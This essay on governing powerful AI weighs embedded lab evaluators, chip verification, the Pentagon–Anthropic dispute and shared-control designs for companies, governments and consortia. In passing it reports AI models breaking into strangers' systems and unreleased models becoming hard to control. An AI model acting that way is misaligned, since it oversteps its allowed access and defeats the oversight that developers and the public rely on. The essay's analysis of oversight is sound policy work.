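OpenAI's arrangement is the more restrictive of the two. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides on any request to see more. In September, Sam Altman had promised employee-level access, but MPR News described the pilot as much more restrictive than he had promised in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026),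 in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but agreed that the pilot fell short of the promise. He also thought Goodfire's project looked a lot like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most worrying condition, because those models are often the strongest. But OpenAI agreed that its nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee will receive Transluce's full findings, and that Transluce can take complaints directly to the committee. The committee is part-time and has hardly any staff of its own, so it badly needs this source of information.

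Apollo also may not publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This prevents a report from spreading one person's mistake. But if an engineer described an executive's secret project, Apollo would need the company's confirmation or independent evidence before telling the public. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such permissions "meta-transparency" rights and describes them as essential.

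### The first result, and who was allowed to read it

METR published its first report from inside Anthropic on November 5. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff there for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

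Readers cannot properly check this estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins by disclosing that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to prevent confidential information from helping other developers. METR could state its main conclusions freely, and it listed the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. The public therefore has to trust METR, rather than Anthropic, about the pace of Anthropic's research.

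A UK House of Commons committee asked Anthropic for METR's full report so it could see the evidence for itself. Anthropic refused on December 4. White (2026), writing for the company in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day in a letter with the same title and asked for a confidential copy by December 11.

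This second request is a good test of Anthropic's reasons. Fear of helping competitors justifies withholding the evidence from the public, but it is a much weaker reason to withhold it from legislators who have agreed to keep it secret. A confidential copy could still leak. If that risk is too high, Anthropic could let a few committee members read the report in a secure room.

### The comparison with bank examiners

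Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to bank supervisors is fair in one respect, since both work on site and see how decisions are made. But a US bank examiner can demand records and question officers under oath, and the examiner's agency can order the bank to stop a practice or remove an executive. The bank must pay the agency fees, but it cannot choose or dismiss its examiners.

Embedded evaluators have none of these powers. If METR found that Anthropic was about to do something very dangerous, it could warn the company and the public, but it couldn't stop the company. AI companies can refuse even government testers. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the UK AI Security Institute.

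Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, makes the harshest case against the comparison. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. It accepts free use of models, which is worth a lot of money. It recently got $10 million through a RAND program funded by Coefficient Giving, whose major donors include investors in Anthropic. METR had only about 35 employees, and Gyges thinks most of them do not work directly on evaluating models.

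Some of this is convincing. An accountant with similar ties to a client would probably have to step aside, and METR's own account of the spring exercise shows that it adjusts its work to preserve relationships. But METR has raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so its survival probably doesn't depend on any single $10 million grant. It has also been harder on Anthropic than a captured evaluator probably would have been. It published several findings that Anthropic would presumably have preferred to avoid, such as the miscounted survey and the possibility that the company had already crossed its own threshold.

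The complaint about staff numbers is weaker. In 2012, JPMorgan lost about $6 billion on derivatives while about 65 examiners from one federal agency worked at the bank. The bank had about 260,000 employees, or 4,000 for each examiner. Even if Anthropic had 10,000 employees, it would have fewer than 1,700 for each of METR's six staff.

The JPMorgan case also shows that legal powers are not enough. A Senate investigation found that the bank had left important data about the trades out of its regular reports to the examiners. Regulators also don't always use the powers they have. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open warnings from its supervisors when it failed in 2023. A law giving embedded evaluators the right to stay and to see everything would be a large improvement, but an assessor should still ask what happened the last time the evaluators objected to something.

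Evaluators have one advantage over bank examiners, whose reports are normally secret. The public can read METR's conclusions and judge whether Anthropic acted on them.

### Insiders who speak out

"Employee-like" access shows evaluators roughly what an ordinary employee would see, but an executive who planned to abuse an AI would hide the plan from ordinary employees. The people most likely to know about it are the few whose help the executive needs.

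Interviews are a poor way to find employees who know about an abuse. Suppose ten of a company's 3,000 employees know about one. Interviews with fifteen randomly chosen employees would include at least one of the ten only about 5% of the time. But if each of the ten had a 10% chance of contacting an evaluator unprompted, there would be a 65% chance that at least one did. Staff therefore need a private way to reach someone outside the company, and whistleblower protection that covers them, far more than evaluators need a few extra interviews.

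Insiders are often the best source on internal governance and on what leaders really intend. The 2026 reports that unreleased models had become hard to control also came from insiders. But insiders may have misunderstood what they saw, hold a grudge, or hope to influence an argument inside the company. An assessor should look for confirmation from a second insider on a different team or from a document.

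Silence from insiders is much weaker evidence. It could mean nothing is wrong, but a company can also produce silence by sharing secrets with very few people, tying pay to the share price or making staff promise not to criticize it. An assessor should ask to see the agreements that departing employees sign.

### When the actor is a government

Few of these methods work on a secret military project. The government publishes nothing that could be graded on a scorecard, and outside evaluators can't enter without its permission. If the military uses a company's model, evaluators at the company may be able to test it, but they probably won't see the classified instructions the military gives it.

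The usual substitutes are legislators with security clearances, inspectors inside the government and courts that can meet in private. They have legal rights that METR lacks, but the executive branch often decides what they learn, and they need experts to interpret it. An assessor could ask whether these overseers have their own technical staff, whether they have seen the instructions given to the AI, and whether they have ever stopped a secret project.

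Insiders can matter even more for checking a government than for checking a company. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, which had no inspection system, and then ran an enormous secret program to develop them. For about 17 years, outsiders could infer almost nothing about Soviet conduct from that promise. Western governments learned the program's true scale largely from scientists who defected, beginning with Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989.

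### Checking chips and data centers

Rival governments will rarely accept each other's word about AI, so an agreement between them would need a way to check compliance. Amodei's plan for slowing AI includes coordination with authoritarian governments, as long as that coordination takes the difficulty of verification seriously. In December, a British minister said that the UK AI Security Institute would publish details of new international technical standards before a G20 meeting in Miami, according to UK Parliament's *USA* (2026). Such standards could at least let two countries agree on what they are measuring.

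Chips are the most promising thing to measure. Training frontier AI takes huge numbers of them, and only a few companies can make the best ones, so inspectors could start from sales records and then count the chips in each data center. Large data centers are also hard to hide. One with 100,000 advanced chips draws over 100 megawatts, about as much as a small city, and needs conspicuous power lines and cooling equipment.

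Counting chips does not reveal what they are doing. A treaty could make that checkable by requiring operators to save copies of a model's weights at regular intervals during training, along with the data used in between. Inspectors would choose some intervals at random, repeat that part of the training on chips they trusted, and see whether the resulting weights nearly matched the saved ones. If the records for 5% of the intervals were false, checking 50 intervals at random would catch at least one false record 92% of the time. An operator that hid a whole training run would have to explain why so many chips had been busy with unrecorded work.

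Two hostile governments would both worry that inspectors might steal the weights or learn the training methods. They could run the checks inside the data center, on equipment that both had examined and that sends out only a pass or a fail. Building equipment that both would trust is probably the hardest part of the scheme.

Random checks work only on sites that inspectors know about. A state could fail to declare old chips, smuggle new ones, or run a stolen model, which takes far fewer chips than training one. As training methods become more efficient, a smaller hidden site can do the same work, so any limit based on the number of chips would need regular revision.

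Even perfect verification would leave most of the six properties untested. Outsiders could confirm that a state was keeping its promise not to train a stronger model, which would be excellent evidence about its track record, but they would not learn who could command the AI the state already had. A government could pass every chip inspection and then use a permitted model to disable a neighbor's power grid.

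### A checklist

The confidence levels in this checklist apply to a frontier company that cooperates. For a secret government project, an assessor should lower nearly all of them unless independent overseers with full access have confirmed the evidence. No favorable finding reaches 90% confidence for an actor about to gain a decisive capability.

| Property | Best available evidence | Confidence it justifies |
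|---|---|---|
| Alignment competence | Reports by embedded evaluators, outsiders' attacks on the actor's monitoring, and its incident forecasts compared with what happened | High that any problem they find is real, but low that they have found the worst one |
| Security | Results of break-in attempts by a skilled outside team, shown in full to the assessor | High that the actor is insecure if the team gets in. If it doesn't, moderate that the actor could stop criminals and low that it could stop a determined state |
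| Internal governance | Charters and contracts, logs that executives cannot edit, and an unannounced order to suspend a model | High about who has formal power, but low about whom staff would obey in a crisis |
| Accountability | Laws and contracts, and cases in which someone has used them against the actor | Fairly high for the present, but low once the actor has a decisive capability |
| Track record | An outsider's complete list of the actor's promises and of occasions when safety conflicted with profit | High that it has broken a promise, and moderate that it would keep another of similar cost |
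| Stated intentions | Actions that would make a later abuse harder, such as giving an outside body a working way to switch off its models | Low for words alone, and moderate if the actor has already given up some control |

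## Comparing companies, governments and consortia

Most evidence about who could be trusted with protective AI concerns companies, because companies have the strongest models. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, knew of no frontier project run by a national government or an international organization. An assessor who prefers a government or international project therefore has to compare real companies, whose mistakes can be examined, with hypothetical projects that have had no chance to make any.

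### The three kinds of actor on six properties

| Property | Company | Government | Consortium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment competence | Has the researchers and models, but its models broke into strangers' systems in 2026 | Would have to hire a company's staff or take the company over | Would depend on its most advanced member |
| Security | At or just below SL3 for OpenAI and Anthropic | Can search intelligence files, vet staff and arrest spies | As weak as the weakest member with access |
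| Internal governance | A board can replace the chief executive, if it finds out in time and staff obey | A clear chain of command, which may end with one person | No single leader can give the orders |
| Accountability | A state can stop or punish it | Courts, legislators and voters can restrain it, but secrecy weakens all of them | Members can restrain one another, but voters have little influence |
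| Track record | Short, with some promises kept and some dropped | Long and very mixed | None at the frontier |
| Stated intentions | A mission that it can reword | A duty to its own citizens, which the next leader may read differently | A treaty, which is hard to change and hard to enforce |

A company could start work soonest. According to Stanton, Amodei argued in November that AI can be the best defense against other AI that people build carelessly or use maliciously. Only a few companies could supply such a system today, and in a fast takeoff there might be no time to build up another actor. A company also has no army or police, so a state can overrule it unless the company's AI gives it a decisive advantage.

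A company needs revenue, and Karpf calls the present race for customers and investors a recipe for the worst possible outcomes. A company also has no mandate from the public. When an interviewer asked Amodei who had elected him and Altman, he replied, "No one. Honestly, no one" (Fortune, 2025).

A government doesn't need to sell its AI, so it could keep a dangerous model in a guarded building for years. It can also order other developers to stop, and voters can remove its leaders. The main argument against trusting a government is that nobody above it can intervene if those checks fail. The US National Security Agency secretly collected records of Americans' phone calls for years, and in March 2013 the director of national intelligence told a Senate hearing that the agency did not knowingly collect data on millions of Americans. Accountability eventually worked, but only after Edward Snowden,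 a contractor, broke the law by revealing the program three months later. A court then found the program unlawful, and Congress ended it.

Governments differ so much that an assessor learns little from the category alone. The assessor could usefully check whether a particular government has recently obeyed a court ruling that it strongly opposed.

A consortium protects best against abuse, because one bad leader is not enough to misuse its AI. Its great weakness is that it can be slow to act. Suppose each of five members independently has an 80% chance of answering an urgent request within a day. The consortium can act within a day only 33% of the time if all five must answer, but 94% of the time if three are enough. Adding members also gives spies more people to recruit.

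### Calls for nationalization

Ackerman argued in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (October 2026) that AI is a weapon of mass destruction and that oligarchs should not control it. There is a good argument for nationalizing AI companies early, because once a company has a decisive capability, it could defy the state, and a takeover would then need its consent.

Politicians have mostly discussed partial ownership. *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking* (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026) reported in June that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the public to own a 50% stake in companies like OpenAI through a wealth fund. Altman told Sanders that he supported public ownership, but not as much as 50%. Trump also liked the general idea and called it "almost" a partnership with the American public.

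If the fund's shares carried no votes, the public would get money but no say in what the AI did. If they carried votes, whoever chose the fund's managers could help choose the company's directors, but would not command the AI directly. Either way, the government would have a conflict of interest, because safety rules could lower the value of the fund's shares. OpenAI was worth about $800 billion in April, so a rule that cut its value by 10% would cost an owner of half the company $40 billion.

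Opponents include people who disagree about much else. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) accused Republicans of hypocrisy for supporting federal stakes in private companies. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that every major technological revolution brings calls for central control. That history is a reason to be skeptical of new calls, although few earlier inventions could have let their owner overpower the state.

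The better objection is that full nationalization would remove the checks that the government and AI companies have on each other. The US government can currently order Anthropic to switch off a model, and Anthropic can refuse to let the government use its models in certain ways. After nationalization, the same officials would run the AI and decide whether it was safe.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

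Anthropic did refuse the government in 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the facts from the court's opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth directed the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on February 24 and gave the company until February 27 to accept, but Anthropic refused on February 26.

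On March 3, Hegseth determined that using Claude in Pentagon systems posed a significant supply-chain risk. Three days later, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. Governments usually apply such designations to suppliers that might spy on them or sabotage their equipment.

Two courts then reached different results about two similar designations:

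- In August, a federal court in California found one of them to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.
- On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other by two votes to one. It relied on a procurement security law from 2018, and found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude presented a national security risk.

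On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's objection that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also said Hegseth had skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress requires. On November 20, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now the September ruling stands, and the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems.

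### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's position implies that the law alone should limit what the military does with AI. It would be strange for a software supplier to decide how an elected government may defend the country, and a commander needs to know that a supplier won't withdraw a system during a battle. But the executive branch's own lawyers often decide in secret what is lawful. Much of the law also assumes that surveillance takes a lot of human work. An agency that buys location data from brokers and uses AI to compile a file on every citizen might not break any law.

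Anthropic's position implies that a developer may refuse to help with some lawful acts. Such refusals partly replace those that soldiers and analysts could once have made. However, the company can drop a contractual limit whenever it likes, and the Pentagon can buy from a competitor with looser terms. The limit on surveillance protected only Americans.

According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. But a developer needs some influence over a deployed model to correct dangerous behavior or switch the model off. If a customer treats this influence as a threat, it will want to hold and modify the model itself, and the developer will then be unable to refuse any use of it.

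Both arguments are reasons for the legislature to set the limits. Congress has a mandate that Anthropic lacks, and it is more independent of the Pentagon than the Pentagon's lawyers are. It could ban specific uses, such as the automated surveillance of citizens, whichever company supplied the model.

The dispute is good evidence that Anthropic would keep at least one promise under pressure. The government's conduct is worrying because it punished a refusal within a week. But it did not seize the model, and it defended its decision in court. A government that meant to use AI against its own citizens might seize the model and not defend its decision in court.

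### Amodei's coalition and Altman's competition

The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both say that no single actor should control the most powerful AI, but they emphasize different solutions. In a September interview, Anthropic's Dario Amodei worried that one government could abuse AI "just as easily as a single company could". The News International's *Dario Amodei reveals who he would trust with control over AI* (2026) reports that he preferred "some kind of joint governance" by democratically elected governments, though he hesitated to call it handing over control.

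Amodei had already taken a related idea to world leaders. *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) describes a closed lunch at the G7 summit in June, where he and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an alliance to set rules for AI. The lunch produced no binding outcome. An alliance led by the United States would address Amodei's concern about a single government only if the other members could stop the United States.

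Altman has repeatedly warned against concentrating power over AI in a few hands, for example in Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. On November 30, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that competition helps prevent such concentration.

If five competitors each hold a decisive capability, any of them can use it alone and the unilateralist's curse applies in full, whereas five governments that hold one jointly can require a majority vote before using it. Competition protects people well when each competitor can offset what the others do, as with most commercial products, but much less if the first to act can settle the outcome.

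Altman and Brockman's statement also supports limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such limits would address the problem more directly, because nobody would hold a decisive capability. But someone would have to enforce them, and would need most of a coalition's powers to do so.

Each proposal serves the interests of the man who makes it. Joint governance could restrain rivals that are catching up with Anthropic, and competition leaves OpenAI in business. An assessor should judge the proposals by how they would work.

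### Designs for shared control

Several researchers have worked out how actors might share control in more detail.

| Design | Who votes | Who can take part | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Global Investment | Shareholders, some with far more votes per share | Investors worldwide, perhaps with a 20% limit per country | The host government can vet technical staff and require protection against spies |
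| One Western project | Mainly the US government | US developers, perhaps with allies | One organization for the state to defend |
| A project modeled on Intelsat | Member states, according to their shares | The United States and its partners first, others later | All members would need to meet a common standard |
| A partnership of mid-sized powers | Member states, through collective governance | Countries other than the United States and China | Members' own chips, in their own territory as far as possible |

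#### Open Global Investment

Bostrom proposes that one or more companies develop AGI and sell shares to people and governments around the world, including rivals of the host country. Rivals who owned part of the project would have less reason to race against or attack it. The host government could still block a product or halt development of more advanced models, but it would promise not to nationalize the company, impose special punitive taxes or force foreigners to sell their shares.

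The argument is strongest when it compares an open company with nationalization. Americans are 4.2% of the world's population. If they shared a national project equally and everyone else had no stake, the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality from 0 to 1, would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. Bostrom estimates a coefficient of 0.90–0.92 for global stock ownership. So an open company could spread the gains a little more evenly across the world than an American government project would, even though the rich own most shares.

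It is easier to distribute a company's wealth widely than to distribute control over it. Bostrom's example has classes of shares with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. If 1% of the shares had 1,000 votes each and the rest had one, the owners of that 1% would hold 91% of the votes. The numbers are only illustrative, and Bostrom would ideally distribute votes widely too, but an assessor should check who holds the votes before taking reassurance from a long list of shareholders.

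Bostrom also suggests placing data centers in several countries, as far as security allows, so that no government could easily seize the whole company. If the United States broke its promises, the other hosts could seize the equipment on their territory as a last resort. Spreading out the data centers protects investors against the host government, but it also gives thieves more sites to target.

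#### One Western project, or an international one

Forethought, a research organization in Oxford, examined whether Western countries should merge their AGI developers into a single project. A merger would end the race among Western companies, but it might make China race harder. One project would be easier to defend than several, but also a more valuable target. Forethought found these effects hard to predict and tentatively opposed a merger, mainly because it would concentrate so much power.

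Forethought's William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar have also proposed Intelsat as a model for an international project. The United States and a small group of partners founded Intelsat in 1964 to run communications satellites. The United States began with 61% of the votes, Western Europe had about 30%, and Canada, Japan and Australia had the rest. Important decisions needed the largest member's share of the votes plus 12.5 percentage points, which came to 73.5% at the start. The United States could therefore block anything, but could not pass an important decision if all the Europeans objected.

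This kind of rule suits protective AI fairly well. The leading country might accept it because nobody could use the AI without its consent, and its partners would also get a real veto. But the votes mean little if American engineers physically control the AI and can ignore the result. Intelsat's members had much less temptation to cheat, because what they risked losing was money and influence over a telephone network.

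Technology could help enforce the votes. Bostrom mentions a mechanism that would let a set number of key-holders together disable critical AI hardware remotely. A consortium could go further and require, say, three of five members' keys to run its strongest model but only two to stop it. No single member could then misuse the AI or halt the project. The members would also have to prevent anyone from copying the weights onto other hardware while the model was running.

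#### A partnership without the superpowers

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry et al., 2025), a memo from an Oxford-led group, proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", mid-sized economies with substantial AI resources. It argues that these countries must otherwise either depend on American or Chinese AI or fall behind. It warned in November 2025 that a supplier could cut off a dependent country. Seven months later, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using Mythos 5.

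The practical case is less convincing. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that in October 2025 the United States had AI computing power equivalent to 1,079,000 NVIDIA H100 chips, while the rest of the G7 had 79,000, or about 7% as much. The EU planned five sites with at least 100,000 chips each by 2027. But the memo's forecast is that a leading cluster will cost over $20 billion by 2028, and the frontier is moving quickly. By the memo's count, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That is a generous estimate of how many the partnership could recruit, because it includes people who left their home countries long ago for American companies.

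The partnership would exist mainly to protect its members' independence and economies. It might check the superpowers, but it would also add another developer to the race. A consortium for protective use would need to say what it would do with its AI in an emergency, and whether it would stop development if others stopped.

### How rivals might respond

Any actor that seems close to a decisive capability gives its rivals a reason to stop it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state made an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, others would sabotage it, first with spying and covert tampering, then with cyberattacks. If those failed, they might bomb its data centers. Because each state would know this, none would make the bid.

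Under nuclear deterrence, a country can retaliate after an attack, but sabotage has to happen before the rival's AI becomes decisive. The saboteur must notice the danger in time, know which data centers matter and be confident that destroying them would be enough. Short leads and hidden research make this harder. A nervous state might attack too early because it could miss its chance if it waited for better evidence.

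A secret national project is the most alarming kind of actor because it looks most like a bid for dominance. A consortium that admits its rivals' inspectors is the least alarming. A private company falls somewhere in between, and a foreign government might assume that the company's own state would take over its AI in a crisis.

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a national race to superintelligence defeats itself. A country would race because it believed that superintelligence would be decisive, but a rival with the same belief would have every reason to attack before losing. Racing also leaves less time for alignment. And if the country won, a few of its officials would hold enough power to overwhelm the democracy that the race was meant to defend. (Critch makes a similar point about companies.)

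The argument shows that racing is much more dangerous than its supporters tend to admit, but not that one side could safely stop alone, because a rival that carried on could get the decisive capability instead. Katzke and Futerman answer that each side should prefer mutual restraint once it understands the dangers, so the obstacle is trust. Even imperfect verification between states is therefore valuable.

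### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945–1949

The closest historical case is the four years in which only the United States had nuclear weapons. The secrecy around the bomb had already weakened democratic control. As Bostrom notes, only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, and Vice President Harry Truman learned of it only after he became president.

In June 1946, the American representative Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or control all dangerous nuclear activities, inspect every country and punish violations, and no country could veto a punishment. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and insisted on keeping its veto. In December, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the plan, while the Soviet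 Union and Poland abstained. The plan then failed in the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it.

The order of the steps was a large part of the problem. The Soviet Union would have had to accept inspections and stop its own program while the United States still had the bomb. The United States would not disarm until it could check that nobody else was building one. A consortium for protective AI would be easier to agree on while its members are still fairly equal, before one of them has AI that the others fear.

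In 1943 Britain and the United States agreed that neither would use the atomic bomb against anyone else without the other's consent, and British scientists then helped to build it. In 1946 Congress passed a law that cut Britain off from American nuclear secrets, so Britain built its own bomb. A partner in an AI consortium should therefore ask what it would still physically control if the leading member changed its laws.

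The monopoly ended when the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, about four years earlier than American intelligence had thought most likely. The bomb closely followed the American design, which spies such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs had passed on.

The United States did not use its nuclear monopoly to conquer the Soviet Union or to stop its nuclear program by force, even during the Soviet blockade of Berlin. This is some evidence that a democracy can hold such a weapon with restraint. But in 1946 the United States had only about nine bombs, and the Soviet Union had an enormous army next to Western Europe. The bomb was not decisive, so the case is weak evidence of how the same government would have behaved if victory had been easy and certain.

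### Three invented actors

Total risk is h + (1 − s − h)q, so the choice depends on q, the danger from everybody else. The inputs below are all invented. A company is assumed to be the most likely both to succeed (s) and to cause a catastrophe (h), while a consortium is assumed to be the least likely to cause one but often to act too late to help.

| Who holds the AI | s | h | Total risk if q is 20% | Total risk if q is 50% |
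|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 0.50 | 0.15 | 22.0% | 32.5% |
| Government | 0.40 | 0.09 | 19.2% | 34.5% |
| Consortium | 0.25 | 0.04 | 18.2% | 39.5% |
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 20.0% | 50.0% |

If the background danger is 20%, the danger with the company is 0.15 + 0.35 × 0.2 = 0.22, so entrusting it would be worse than entrusting nobody. The consortium is the best choice at 20% but the worst of the three actors at 50%, because it has a 71% chance of making no difference, compared with 35% for the company.

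With these inputs, the best choice changes three times as the background danger rises:

| Background danger (q) | Lowest total risk |
|---|---|
| Below about 14% | Nobody |
| 14% to 25% | Consortium |
| 25% to 37.5% | Government |
| Above 37.5% | Company |

Small changes to the inputs can also reverse the ranking. If the consortium's chance of causing a catastrophe were 6% instead of 4%, its total risk at a background danger of 20% would be 19.8%, and the government would be the better choice. If a national project provoked its rivals and raised the government's h from 9% to 12%, its total risk would be 21.6%, worse than entrusting nobody. No assessor can estimate these probabilities to within two or three percentage points, so the calculation can't show which kind of actor is best in reality.

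It is more useful for finding what to improve. Suppose the consortium agreed on emergency procedures in advance, which raised its chance of success from 25% to 40% without making it more dangerous. With a background danger of 50%, its total risk would fall from 39.5% to 32%, slightly below the company's. The case for a company in an emergency therefore depends heavily on whether governments have prepared a faster alternative.
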